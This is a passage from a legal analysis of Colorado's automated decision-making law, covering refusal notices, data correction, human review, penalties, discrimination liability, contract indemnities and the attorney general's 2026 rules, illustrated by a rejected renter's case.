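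The date of the decision is not always obvious. A landlord who rents her only vacant apartment to the fifth of fifty applicants may never formally reject the other forty-nine. The better view is that she denied them all the apartment when she signed the lease, though she could argue that she made no decision about the files she never opened. An applicant who hears nothing may not know that the thirty days have started.

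The deployer has to give only those details of the tool and its data that the developer has supplied. If the screening company never told the landlord where it gets eviction records, the landlord can leave the source out, though the company may have violated section 6-1-1702. The statute sets no deadline for answering a request for these details, but the attorney general's draft rules would set one.

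Deployers can withhold trade secrets and information that other laws protect if they tell the person they are doing so. A landlord could therefore withhold the formula behind a score, but would still have to describe the part the score played. A separate clause lets businesses withhold information if federal law forbids them to disclose it, or if disclosing it would compromise legally required programs against fraud, money laundering and similar threats. This clause does not require them to tell the person they have done so.

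All of these notices must be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities and to people with limited English.

### Federal credit notices and student records

The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and, where it applies, the Fair Credit Reporting Act already require lenders to send a letter when they refuse credit. A lender can use the same letter to comply with Colorado's law, but only if it also contains what Colorado requires. The lender could add a brief statement that a covered tool materially influenced the decision, with instructions for getting more information and using the new rights.

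The statute offers this arrangement only to creditors. Landlords often owe applicants an FCRA notice too, and nothing in the statute stops them from combining the two notices. The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law would expressly allow it.

Schools subject to the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal law on student records, can send their notices and disclosures through the channels they already use under FERPA. They can also handle corrections and reviews through their existing procedures for records and appeals, if these offer a reasonable way to request a correction and, where applicable, reconsideration.

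This works better for a current student who loses a scholarship than for a rejected applicant, because FERPA gives rights only to people who have attended the school and to their parents. The ADMT Act's clause on corrections and reviews refers to a request from "a parent, guardian, or eligible student", so the school's procedures might not cover someone who was never admitted. A college could open its appeals to applicants, but the statute does not clearly require this.

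### Correcting the data

After an adverse outcome, a person can ask the deployer for instructions on how to request the personal data used in the decision and correct anything "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate". Read literally, this provision requires the deployer only to provide instructions. But the same section mentions a "right to request correction" and refers to the part of the Privacy Act on consumers' rights over their data, so a deployer that sent instructions and then ignored a justified request would probably violate the law. The draft rules would require an actual correction.

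Legislators also made several of the Privacy Act's exceptions inapplicable to the new right, including the one that excludes people acting as employees or job applicants. Those people can therefore use the right.

The statute exempts scores, predictions, opinions and "protected evaluations" from correction, but does not define the last term. People disagree about whether a renter should be able to see her score. The draft rules treat the score as personal data that she can request. Crenshaw objects that people could use disclosed scores to infer how a company's proprietary model works, and wants deployers to disclose only the categories of data used to produce them.

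Correcting a record does not automatically reopen the decision. The statute provides for reconsideration only alongside human review, and limits both to what is commercially reasonable. A landlord could therefore delete a mistaken eviction record but leave the rental refusal in place, if a review would not have been commercially reasonable. This is a serious weakness, because most people who ask for a correction also want the decision reconsidered.

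### Human review

The deployer chooses the reviewer, who must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The statute then sets four conditions. The reviewer must:

- consider relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training to conduct the review;
- not default to the tool's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, material limitations and categories of inputs, and the principal factors behind it.

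The statute does not define "primary evidence", but the term presumably means original documents, such as a court record or a letter from a previous landlord, rather than a summary the tool produced. The statute also does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the decision, so a manager who met the conditions could review her own refusal. The draft rules would require a different reviewer whenever feasible.

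The condition about information may be hard to meet, because a reviewer will usually need the developer's help to understand the principal factors behind a score, and the list of documents that developers must supply does not mention those factors. The developer must provide instructions for human review "where applicable" and whatever the deployer needs for its disclosures, but these may not cover the factors. The definition of meaningful human review does not require anyone to disclose source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or other trade secrets. If the screening company will not explain what lowered a score, even a conscientious landlord may be unable to carry out a review that meets the definition.

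The statute does not explain how to judge whether a review is commercially reasonable. It requires a review "to the extent" that it is commercially reasonable, which suggests that a landlord who cannot afford a long investigation may still have to do a short one. A landlord with four apartments has the same duties as a company with 5,000, but she has a better excuse for refusing a review, since she may have nobody trained to do it. The statute does not require her to tell the applicant why she refused. The draft rules would put the burden of proof on the deployer, and would presume that a review is reasonable after a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", with housing as the main example.

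### A refusal on March 4, 2027

Suppose a renter named Ana applies to a small property company for an apartment in Denver. The company's screening software gives her a score of 540, and the company refuses anyone below 600. Her score is low partly because her file includes an eviction that belongs to another woman with the same name. The software also doesn't count a housing voucher that would pay most of her rent.

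| Date | What happens | What the statute requires |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | Ana applies online, where a link beside the form mentions the software | Notice before use; a prominent link is enough |
| March 4 | The company refuses her | The thirty days and the three-year record period begin |
| March 12 | The company rents the apartment to someone else | Nothing prevents this |
| April 2 | The company emails Ana the disclosure | Due by April 3 |
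| April 5 | Ana asks for her data, a correction and a human review | No deadline for her to ask |
| May 14 | A manager removes the eviction, considers the voucher and reverses the refusal | No fixed deadline for the review; the draft rules would allow until May 20 |
| March 4, 2030 | The company has kept its records for three years | Minimum period ends |

The company has obeyed the law and Ana has won her review, but she still has no apartment. The act does not require the company to hold an apartment during a review, offer her the next vacancy or pay her anything. The draft rules would suspend a refusal "where possible" while a correction or review is pending, but the apartment was gone more than three weeks before she asked for either.

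Ana's rights began with the refusal, not the letter, so she could have followed the link on March 4 and requested a review while the apartment was still empty. But until the letter came, she might not have known that the score had counted against her or that her file contained a mistake.

Ana would be worse off if the company declined to do a review. Suppose it removed the eviction and reran the software, and her new score was 585, still below 600. She would have no more wrong data to correct. The formula is flawed because it omits her voucher, so only a person could take the voucher into account. If the company could show that it had nobody qualified and could not reasonably pay for a reviewer, Ana would still be refused even though her file was now accurate.

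The same eviction record might also come up when she applies to another landlord. The ADMT Act gives her rights against deployers, and the screening company owes her nothing directly in its role as developer. Correcting the property company's copy of her file may leave the screening company's copy unchanged, and the next landlord could buy a score based on that uncorrected copy. To prevent that, she would normally have to dispute the record with the screening company under the FCRA.

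Ana may get none of this if the property company says it refused her because of her income and the score had no effect. The link on the website shows only that the company uses screening software, and she would have to rely on the attorney general to investigate.

The company's records might show what happened, but the act gives Ana no right to see them. The records need only be sufficient to demonstrate compliance, and the company may discard them after March 4, 2030, unless another law requires longer retention. If the manager had instead confirmed the refusal on May 14, Ana could argue that this was a new decision whose records must be kept until May 14, 2030. The statute does not settle this, so a careful company would keep the records until the later date.

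## Who enforces the law, and who is liable for discrimination?

Section 6-1-1706 of the ADMT Act covers breaches of the new duties. If the property company in the example above had never sent Ana her letter, only the attorney general could have sued over it. Section 6-1-1707 covers discrimination and sets out how a landlord and its software company share liability. If the property company had refused Ana because of her race, she could have sued under existing discrimination law, even if every letter had arrived on time.

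### Penalties for breaking the new duties

Any violation of the act is a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. Normally, county district attorneys can enforce the Consumer Protection Act alongside the attorney general, and consumers can sue for damages, according to *Chapter 29*, the Colorado Judicial Branch's guide to jury instructions in such cases. A consumer who wins can usually recover at least her actual losses, according to Public.Law's online copy of the damages provision, *C.R.S. Section 6-1-113*.

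The ADMT Act blocks district attorneys and consumers from suing over its duties on documentation, records, notices, corrections and reviews. It does not affect other consumer-protection claims, so a renter might still be able to sue a landlord that falsely told her it used no screening software.

The attorney general has less to prove than a consumer would. The state does not have to show that the violation caused anyone a loss, as the Colorado Judicial Branch notes. The ADMT Act's entry in the list of deceptive practices also does not require the business to have acted knowingly or recklessly, so even a landlord who forgot to send explanations has violated the act.

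The maximum penalty is still $20,000 per violation, counted separately for each consumer. The penalty statute, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, raises the maximum to $50,000 if the victim is elderly and allows a further penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation of a court order or injunction. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act* (2019) records that legislators raised the $20,000 and $50,000 limits that year from $2,000 and $10,000.

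If a landlord failed to explain its refusals to forty applicants, ten of them elderly, the maximum penalty would be $1.1 million, with $600,000 for the thirty younger applicants and $500,000 for the ten elderly ones. A court could impose far less. The money would go to the state's general fund, not to the applicants, who might benefit more from an injunction ordering the landlord to send the explanations.

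### Sixty days to correct a violation

If the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, the business has sixty days to cure it after receiving a notice of violation. Colorado Legislative Council Staff described the bill as letting the attorney general seek an injunction even after a cure, but the signed act contains no such provision. A business that fixes the problem in time can probably avoid a lawsuit.

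The act does not define what counts as curing a violation. A landlord who forgot to send an explanation can send it late, but a landlord who missed a notice due before the decision can no longer give it on time. The attorney general could treat the missed notice as incurable, or could accept a prominent notice for future applicants, which would not help the people the landlord had already turned down.

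The attorney general can skip the sixty-day cure period for knowing or repeated violations, but the act does not define "repeatedly". Suppose a landlord's faulty template leaves the same information out of forty letters. Under the penalty statute, those would be forty violations, but the landlord could reasonably call them one mistake. The landlord's reading seems better, because otherwise any business with many applicants could lose the cure period over a single software error.

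If the attorney general discovers another violation during a lawsuit and the business corrects it within sixty days of written notice, the court may reduce the penalty.

The subsection on cures expires on January 1, 2030. From then on, the attorney general can sue without warning, though the office could still choose to give one. The same subsection requires a report to legislators every January starting in 2028, so that requirement expires too. As written, the act guarantees only two reports, in 2028 and 2029.

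Those reports must give the number of actions the attorney general has filed and completed, the cure periods offered, the cure periods that businesses missed, and the cases where no cure was possible. They do not have to include the number of complaints, so if the office reports three lawsuits in a year, legislators may be unable to tell whether businesses are obeying the law or the office lacks the staff to pursue violations.

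### What a discrimination claimant must prove

The state's main discrimination statute is the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act (CADA). The rules under it cover employment, housing, public accommodations and advertising (Colorado Civil Rights Commission, *3 Colo. Code Regs. § 708-1-10.1*). These areas overlap only partly with the ADMT Act's seven, so someone refused a car loan may have to rely on another law, such as the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

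The Colorado Civil Rights Division, a state agency, investigates complaints of discrimination in jobs, housing and public accommodations. Its director decides whether there is enough evidence. If there is, the agency must try to settle the dispute. If not, the person who complained can appeal to the commission.

People have only 300 days to file a job discrimination complaint, according to the Colorado Civil Rights Division's *Colorado Law Prohibits Discrimination in Employment* (2024). An applicant rejected on March 4, 2027, would have until December 29. She should receive her ADMT explanation by April 3, but the ADMT Act does not pause the filing deadline while she waits for a human review.

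A claimant who alleges disparate treatment usually starts by showing that she belongs to a protected group, applied for the job, was qualified and did not get it. The employer must then give a lawful reason for rejecting her. She can answer that this reason is a pretext that hides the real one, as the legal guide *Fair Employment Laws* explains. Under CADA, she must show that unlawful intent was a "determining factor", according to *Litigation of a CADA Case*, another guide for lawyers. In disability cases, however, once the claimant has made her initial case, the employer must prove that it had a sufficient justification.

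Software can make pretext hard to prove. If an employer rejected everyone who scored below 600 and an applicant scored 540, her score really was the reason she was rejected. She would need other evidence of intent, such as records showing that managers overrode low scores for white applicants but not for Black ones.

A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent, and *Federal and State Anti-Discrimination Laws* says that most federal discrimination laws recognize such claims. Someone suing under a Colorado statute would have to show that it allows them too, and would also need data on other applicants. *An Age Discrimination Case* says that the claimant has the ultimate burden of persuasion in both intentional discrimination and disparate impact cases.

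The ADMT Act helps claimants modestly. After a refusal, a claimant can request details and learn which company made the tool and what types of data it used, so she knows whom to sue and what to ask for in court. The deployer's records may provide further evidence. A lender or landlord cannot defend itself by arguing that it sent every required notice or that a computer produced the score.

### Dividing fault between a lender and its vendor

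Section 6-1-1707 allows a claimant to hold a developer or deployer liable under state discrimination law for a decision that a covered tool materially influenced. This could matter a great deal for developers, because discrimination statutes mostly concern the employer or landlord who makes the decision, rather than the company that made the software. But a developer might argue that the section only divides liability that other laws already impose, since the act creates no new right to sue, and courts may have to settle the question.

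When both businesses are liable, the court divides fault according to each one's contribution. The act provides no formula, but a court might consider who chose the data, who set the cutoff, and who knew about the problem but kept using the tool. The section itself neither allows a court to assign part of the fault to the claimant nor makes either business pay the other's share, though other laws might.

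Suppose a borrower proves that a mortgage lender violated a Colorado discrimination law by refusing her a loan. The vendor's score unfairly marked down applicants like her. The lender ignored the vendor's warning that the score was unreliable for people with short credit histories and set a high cutoff. The court awards her $200,000 and finds the lender 70 percent at fault and the vendor 30 percent.

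| Situation | Lender pays | Vendor pays | Borrower receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay | $140,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| The vendor is bankrupt | $140,000 | Nothing | $140,000 |
| The vendor had sold the score only for choosing whom to send advertisements | Probably $200,000 | Nothing | $200,000 |

The borrower bears the loss if the vendor goes bankrupt. Under the joint liability in Senator Rodriguez's August 2025 bill, she might have been able to collect the full amount from the lender. She could also lose money by suing only the lender, if the court assigned 30 percent of the fault to a vendor she had not sued. The act preserves the ordinary court rules for adding parties, so if she learned the vendor's name early, she could try to add it to the case and recover its $60,000 share.

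The last row of the table shows how a developer can avoid liability. Under the Colorado General Assembly's text, a developer is liable only if the tool materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer had "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Any one item in that list is enough to meet the second condition. If the vendor's contract limited the score to advertising but its salespeople promoted it for loan approvals, the vendor could still be liable.

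This rule gives developers a reason to describe their products' intended uses narrowly. That could help a lender that reads the instructions, but a developer might also disclaim a use it knows most of its customers want. The borrower would then have to find evidence, such as sales emails or the way the developer set up the software, that the developer had intended that use.

### Contracts that shift the blame

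Software contracts often contain an *indemnity*, a promise by one business to cover the other's losses. Suppose the mortgage lender had agreed to cover everything its vendor might owe in discrimination cases. Without the new law, the vendor could have paid its $60,000 to the borrower and then recovered that amount from the lender, which would have ended up paying the full $200,000.

The ADMT Act voids the lender's promise to cover the vendor, so the vendor must pay its own $60,000. If the contract had instead required the vendor to cover the lender, the lender could not have recovered its $140,000 from the vendor. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, advise businesses to review their AI contracts immediately. Lowenstein warns that clauses in existing agreements may become unenforceable when the act takes effect.

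The argument for the ban is that a business has less reason to prevent discrimination if it can pass on the whole cost. Without the ban, a large vendor could require every small lender it supplied to accept a clause passing that cost on to the lender, and a court's division of fault would then have little effect on what the vendor paid.

The ban has several limits. A developer that gave deployers the documentation the act requires can still enforce an indemnity for uses outside those it intended or sold the tool for. Developers and deployers can also buy insurance. The ban covers only discrimination under Colorado law, so it would not void an indemnity for a purely federal claim, though federal law might. It also does not cover penalties for missing notices. If a lender sent incomplete explanations because its vendor had withheld information, their contract could require the vendor to reimburse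 the lender for the penalty.

The ban may be harder to apply to settlements. Many lawsuits, including Mary Louis's case against SafeRent, end without a final ruling on discrimination. The ban applies to damages for acts "in violation of" Colorado's discrimination laws, so a vendor that settled could argue that nobody had established a violation and that the lender still had to pay. A court might reject this argument because it would make the ban easy to avoid, but the act does not address it.

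### A new attorney general and governor

Phil Weiser will be attorney general for only the first eleven days after the ADMT Act takes effect. He was elected governor on November 3, 2026 (Frank, 2026, *Phil Weiser easily wins Colorado's governor's race against Victor Marx*), and will succeed Polis in January. KOAA's *Democrat Jena Griswold projected to become Colorado’s next Attorney General* (2026) projected that Griswold, the secretary of state, would defeat the Republican Michael Allen. She takes over as attorney general on January 12, 2027.

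Weiser openly criticized the 2024 Act. His office's actions are the clearest guide to his approach to the new law. It drafted the rules and told businesses that it would concentrate on the worst violations, a promise that will not bind Griswold.

Attorney General-elect Jena Griswold does not appear to have taken a public position on the ADMT Act. Her campaign's *Attorney General-Elect Jena Griswold Announces Top Hires and Transition Team*, published on December 3, names Kara Veitch as her chief deputy. Veitch was Governor Polis's chief legal counsel from 2021 to 2026, including when he signed the 2024 Act. The transition team includes James Coleman, the senate president who sponsored the new law. Griswold will therefore have people around her who know the subject, but these appointments are weak evidence of how strictly she will enforce the law.

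The cure period ends in 2030, during her four-year term. If legislators vote to extend the cure period, the bill will go to Weiser to sign or veto.

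## What do the attorney general's rules add?

On November 19, 2026, six weeks before the ADMT Act takes effect, the attorney general adopted rules under it. The rules define when a score matters enough for the act to apply and what a landlord must do when a rejected applicant asks for a person to reconsider her application. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, an article for recruiters, quotes parts of the adopted text and notes that the rules are not yet final. A Colorado agency must still file and publish a rule after adopting it. The two public drafts give more detail, but some of it may have changed before adoption.

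### From June questions to November rules

The Colorado attorney general's office says it began work on the rules in June with a paper of background and questions, and took informal comments until July 13. On August 11 it filed a complete draft with the secretary of state. In the accompanying notice, the office asked the public to choose between two tests for "materially influence" and raised open questions about software vendors and developers.

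The attorney general's office issued a revised draft on October 6, which comments received by September 4 could shape. The revision put material influence in a new Rule 6, moving disclosures from Rule 6 to Rule 7 and consumer rights from Rule 7 to Rule 8. Comments on the two drafts therefore use different numbers for the same provisions.

At the hearing on October 26, technology, banking and other business groups complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, filed joint comments the same day asking for stronger rules, and EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified. Written comments closed that night, and the adopted text is dated November 18, so the office had a little over three weeks to consider them.

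### When a score counts as an influence

The statute lets the attorney general use "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators" to clarify what "materially influence" means. In August the Colorado Department of Law proposed a broader standard and a narrower one that required the output to be a substantial factor.

Under both standards, the state would presume that a score had influenced a decision if the score was about the person in question, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. A score that had only filtered the information the decision-maker saw could also trigger the presumption. The business could then try to prove otherwise, which is where the choice of standard mattered most.

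Suppose a manager sees that a renter has a score of 540, then reads her pay stubs and calls her last landlord, who reports months of unpaid rent. The manager turns her down. Under the broader standard, the company would have needed evidence that his judgment was independent of the score, such as a decision he recorded before seeing it. Under the narrower standard, the company could have relied on the pay stubs and the phone call, as long as he understood them and had the authority to act on them. The renter would probably have received an explanation only under the broader standard.

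The law blog Byte Back also predicted that the narrower standard would make it easier for businesses to argue that a tool fell outside the act. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, an analysis by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, said the choice of standard would determine whether the act covered some of the most common recruiting tools.

Crenshaw reports that the October draft, which used the narrower standard, also accepted consistently applied cutoffs as grounds to rebut the presumption. A landlord who refuses everyone earning less than three times the rent could use her income cutoff to show that a low score made no difference. A cutoff on the score itself should not help her, because the score would then decide the outcome.

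The adopted rules seem to apply the presumption more widely. In the passages Staney quotes, it arises when a tool produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about someone and the deployer reviews that output before or during the decision. These passages do not require the output to match the outcome. In an example about a hiring manager, the presumption likewise arises because the manager saw the score.

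To rebut the presumption, a business can show that the person deciding:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had authority to conduct that review;
- had expertise in the subject.

A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence. If the software recommends a renter and the landlord refuses her anyway, the presumption may still arise, but the landlord can easily rebut it.

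Crenshaw had objected that a presumption based on agreement with the tool "penalizes accuracy" and gives businesses less reason to have people review decisions. He is right that agreement proves little. But he wanted the department to replace the matching requirement with a test of the reviewer's independence. Dropping the requirement while keeping the presumption leaves businesses with more to disprove.

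The case for a presumption is that the landlord, unlike the applicant, knows what her manager read. The presumption need not discourage human review, because a real review is the main way to rebut it. The burden of rebutting it will fall hardest on small landlords who keep no notes. Staney quotes Fisher Phillips's warning that "a human made the final call" is not enough by itself.

The adopted presumption is nearly the opposite of the one CCIA proposed for general-purpose tools under full human authority. But the narrower standard gives some support to the consumer groups' call for stronger rules, because a score can contribute to a rental application's refusal without being a substantial factor in it, and the renter then has no right to an explanation.

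### What a refusal letter must contain

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft turned the statute's plain-language description into a detailed specification. A letter would have to give:

- **The principal reasons**, in specific terms, such as "credit score and length of employment".
- **Inferences.** If a tool guessed someone's socioeconomic status from her job history and address, the letter would have to state this and identify the data behind the guess.
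- **The person's score**, if it was among the principal reasons, as in the draft's example of the tenant with a damage risk of 82 out of 100.
- **Automatic-denial factors**, such as a credit score of 580 or a three-year-old felony conviction.
- **Missing information**, if an incomplete file led to the refusal, and what the applicant would need to supply.

The letter would also have to describe what any human reviewer did. A landlord with both an email and a postal address for the applicant would have to send it to both.

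Under the draft rules, a business that cannot explain how a tool influenced a decision, or how it used the person's data, does not comply. The statute excuses a landlord who cannot name a data source because the developer never disclosed it. The draft rules have no similar excuse for a landlord who does not know why a score counted against someone. This would give landlords a strong reason to avoid scores that nobody can explain to them.

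However, an exception in the August draft could deprive many renters of this detail. A business that already had to send a notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act could use that notice instead if it added the information about the tool and the person's rights. It did not have to add the principal reasons for its decision, and a credit-reporting notice need not fully explain why a landlord rejected an applicant. Since landlords often buy reports from screening companies, renters like Mary Louis might have received the least informative notices.

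Among law firms that advise businesses, Fisher Phillips wrote that the draft went "well beyond the statute", and Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warned of more operational work than the statutes suggest. The department has a good reason to require the principal reasons for a refusal, because a description without them would be of little use to anyone who wanted to correct an error or ask for a review.

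#### Naming the sources of data

If a renter asks for more information, the landlord must tell her the "types, categories, and sources" of the personal data. Under the August draft, the landlord would have to name each source, such as a particular court, school or data broker. If a broker got an eviction record from elsewhere, the landlord would have to name the original source too. The October draft added a presumption that a deployer, such as the landlord, knows where its vendors get their data.

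Crenshaw called naming every source infeasible for businesses with many suppliers. He argued that the statute would not need to mention categories if it required this, and proposed general descriptions such as "public records". But the statute lists sources *as well as* categories, and his reading makes the word "sources" almost redundant. A renter who learns only that a mistake came from "public records" will also struggle to get it corrected. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, similarly argues that a person needs to know the grounds of a decision before she can investigate what is wrong with it.

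His objection to the presumption of knowledge is stronger, because a rule presuming that the deployer knows more than the developer has told it is hard to reconcile with the statute.

The August draft would have required a web link that showed the information immediately and an answer to mailed or emailed requests within ten business days. According to Staney, the adopted rules allow fifteen days.

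### Tools built from other companies' software

A company that sells tenant scores may have built its product around another company's model. The August draft calls such a company a *midstream developer*. It would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain the documentation for any covered tool inside its product, and pass that documentation on to its customers. Otherwise a landlord might learn about the screening company's own software but nothing about the model it relies on.

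The draft's example, an application that uses large language models from other companies, shows a weakness in the rule. A developer must document only the uses it intended, marketed or contracted for, so a tenant-screening company that uses a general model may have no documentation about tenant screening from the model's developer to pass on. The draft asked for the documents only "to the extent possible". It also mistakenly cited the statute's section on deployers' notices instead of the one on developers' documentation.

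The August draft would also have helped human reviewers, who must understand the principal factors behind a score. Under the draft, developers "should" include instructions, as appropriate, for working out the main factors behind an output. The department used "must" for most developer duties, so a reluctant developer could have treated this provision as advice.

The department also asked whether developers should have to disclose how they had tested a tool, or that they had not tested it. This requirement would have restored a little of what the legislature removed when it repealed the 2024 Act, since a landlord might hesitate to rely on a score if the developer admitted it had not tested the tool. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) lists testing among the things developers would disclose, but the draft rule did not mention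 it.

Another open question concerned vendors that run a tool themselves and send only the results. The department asked whether a landlord who never logs in to the software should still be responsible for every notice, and whether the vendor should have to help the landlord find and correct data. Making the landlord responsible would be simplest for renters, because the landlord is the one they know. But a landlord who does not hold the data can do little without the vendor's help.

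### Seeing a score and correcting a file

Under the drafts, a rejected applicant could see her score but not have it corrected. Crenshaw objects to disclosing scores partly because of the risk of fraud. One applicant learns little about a formula from her own score. Someone who submits many slightly different applications could learn more, so the worry has some basis, but the August draft let businesses verify a person's identity before releasing her data.

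Under the August draft, a renter's word would be enough to establish that data was wrong if the landlord got it from someone else and had no documents to support it. In the earlier example, Ana's file contained an eviction that belonged to another woman with the same name. The property company would have to accept Ana's correction if it had only an unsupported entry from a data broker, but if it had the court record, she might have to show that she was not the tenant in the case.

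The draft also linked corrections to reconsideration more closely than the statute does. After correcting her data, a person could ask the business to repeat the decision with the right data and send her the result. This would help people who were turned down only because of errors in their data. It would not have changed the outcome for Ana, because her corrected score of 585 was still below the company's cutoff of 600.

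If third parties hold the data, the October draft gave the deployer fifteen days to send the person a list of all of them, with instructions for contacting each. Crenshaw asked that deployers get forty-five days and have to name only the company that supplied the data directly. For Ana, that would probably be the screening company, whose file she most needs to correct. But if the screening company had bought the eviction record from a broker, the mistake could return with the next update.

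### What counts as a human review

The August draft would require the reviewer, whenever feasible, to be someone other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. Upper management could not steer the reviewer's decision, and the business would have to protect reviewers from retaliation.

The reviewer would first decide what kind of review could change the result. If the tool had malfunctioned, the business might fix it and run it again. If the tool had worked but lacked important information, such as Ana's uncounted housing voucher, the reviewer would look at further evidence.

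One of the draft's examples offers people much less. A shopper applies for a store credit card at the checkout and a tool turns her down. The reviewer can stop after confirming that the tool worked properly and that her credit score was below the limit. This may be sensible, because she had offered no new evidence. But a landlord could be tempted to treat every request the same way, and a renter who does not know what the tool left out may not know what evidence to send.

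The August draft listed seven factors for judging whether a review is commercially reasonable, including the harm to the person, whether it was reversible, the cost of the review, the size of the business and the supply of qualified reviewers. The draft also set a presumption in favor of a review in housing cases like Ana's. To overcome it, a business would have to show that the review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome, so a small landlord could not refuse Ana a review merely because it was inconvenient.

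Crenshaw objected that the October draft was more prescriptive than the statute, which he described as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. But the statute also requires the reviewer to consider relevant evidence and not default to the tool's output, and rules on independence help reviewers do both. The draft's protection from management influence does go further than the statute's text, but a reviewer who feared for her job would probably not have meaningful authority to overrule her boss.

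The department also barred automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review. Staney reports that the adopted rules still say AI "may not assist". In the August draft, the ban didn't cover tools used solely to translate or summarize material for human review, because the statute's definition of the technology excludes them. The ban also fit awkwardly with a provision in the same draft that let a business repair a faulty tool and run it again as part of a review.

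Under the adopted rules, a business has ten days to confirm receipt of a request for review and forty-five days to complete the review. The August draft also required a written response with reasons specific to the person's evidence, and a record of the reviewer, the available evidence and the reasons for the decision. Thornhill had asked for records of this kind, which would let the attorney general check whether the reviewer had considered the case or only signed a form.

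### The dispute over time and cost

Crenshaw asked the department for twelve months or, failing that, a grace period or a staged start. He also complained that it had published no figures on compliance costs, which is reasonable given that the rules apply to every landlord, bank and employer that uses such tools. Critics could pursue this complaint under state procedure, which let anyone request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of a proposed rule's publication in the Colorado Register.

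The attorney general could not have granted the whole request, because the statute itself requires the notices, explanations and reviews from January 1, 2027, and a regulation cannot postpone a statute. He could have delayed the details he had added, such as the requirement to name data brokers. A landlord would then have had to send a simpler letter in January and a fuller one later.

The department promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw pointed out that this promise does not bind future enforcement or define those words. He asked the department to write the promise into the rules. He also asked it to clarify that "knowing" and "repeated" violations, for which a business can lose its sixty days to correct a mistake, mean systemic or uncorrected ones.

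A binding promise would have given businesses more certainty, but it would also have weakened the law. A landlord can violate the act without intending to, and a renter who never gets her letter is no better off if the landlord forgot to send it. The nonbinding version lets the office overlook honest mistakes in the first months and still act if many renters are going without explanations.

### Could the attorney general write all these rules yet?

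Read literally, the act does not give the attorney general his general power to write rules, in section 6-1-1706(5), until January 1, 2027, more than a month after he used it. Its list of provisions that take effect immediately includes the next subsection, on adding parties to lawsuits, but not subsection (5).

This affects some rules more than others, because the more specific instructions to the attorney general took effect at once. The draft rule on consumer rights relied on one of those instructions, and another covered the rule on refusal letters. None covered the rules on midstream developers and developers' documentation. The power to define "materially influence" is also part of subsection (5), so this affects the presumption too.

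The department cited two other powers. One is the 2024 Act's rulemaking power, which lets the attorney general implement and enforce part 17. That act remains in statute until the end of 2026, so the power existed in November. But the legislature granted it to carry out the old part 17, and it ends on the day the new rules take effect. A challenger could argue that the attorney general cannot use it to interpret the law that replaces the 2024 Act.

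The other fallback is section 6-1-108(1), which allows rules "necessary to administer" the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. It is the better one because the power is permanent and the ADMT Act is part of the Consumer Protection Act. A challenger might still argue that rules are not necessary to administer provisions that are not yet in force, but the rules take effect on the same day as the provisions.

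A court might also treat the list as a drafting mistake. Nobody can sue under the new act before 2027, so there was no reason to bring a subsection on adding parties into effect in May 2026. Legislators would have wanted the power to write rules by January 1 to start early. If a court disagreed and held some of the rules invalid, the draft's severability clause would preserve the others, and the attorney general could adopt the invalid ones again after January 1. Until he did, courts would have to apply the bare words "non-de minimis factor", and a renter's landlord would no longer start with a presumption against her.

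Published criticism has focused on how far the rules go, rather than on when the power to write them began. Fisher Phillips and Crenshaw both argue that parts of the drafts exceed the statute, an objection that would apply even if the attorney general had every power he cited. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* treats the act's start as conditional on finished rules, but the adoption of the rules in November makes that less likely to matter.

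## What does the law mean for hiring and the workplace?

An employer that uses software to help choose, promote, pay or dismiss people is a deployer under the ADMT Act and has the same duties of notice, explanation and review as other deployers, such as landlords. The Act gives rights to employees and job applicants, whom the Colorado Privacy Act excludes. For that reason, the National Law Review, a legal news site, described the law as "narrower in scope and broader in reach" than the 2024 Act. But the 2024 Act already covered employment decisions about Colorado residents, so for most of these people the new rights replace older ones.

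### Employees, applicants and contractors

SB 26-189 gives rights to employees, to job applicants who live in Colorado, and to anyone else whom a business operating in the state evaluates for an opportunity there. It therefore protects a Texan who applies for a job in Denver, but probably not one who applies to the same company's Houston office. It does protect a Denver resident who applies for the Houston job.

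Employers in other states may struggle to tell whether they must comply. The act applies to anyone "doing business in Colorado" but does not define the phrase, and an Ohio company with no Colorado office may still hire a Coloradan to work from home. The law firm Proskauer concluded that, because people apply online, no employer can assume it is entirely outside the law. It suggested that employers consider whether to follow the law for applicants nationwide. They would have to send more letters, but would not have to work out which applicants Colorado protects.

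The work must also be a job that "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship", which leaves out many freelancers and gig workers. The act takes its definition of an employee from Colorado's wage law, which excludes people who work largely free of a company's control and have an independent trade. If a delivery app's software drops a courier who is legally a contractor, the company does not have to give her an explanation. The label in her contract does not settle her status, but she might have to win a dispute over it before she could use her rights under the act. A trial contract that could lead to a permanent job is more clearly covered, because it "may create" employment.

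The exemptions for insurers and health-care organizations do not cover their own hiring, so a Denver hospital that uses software to rank applicants for a nursing job must give each rejected nurse an explanation.

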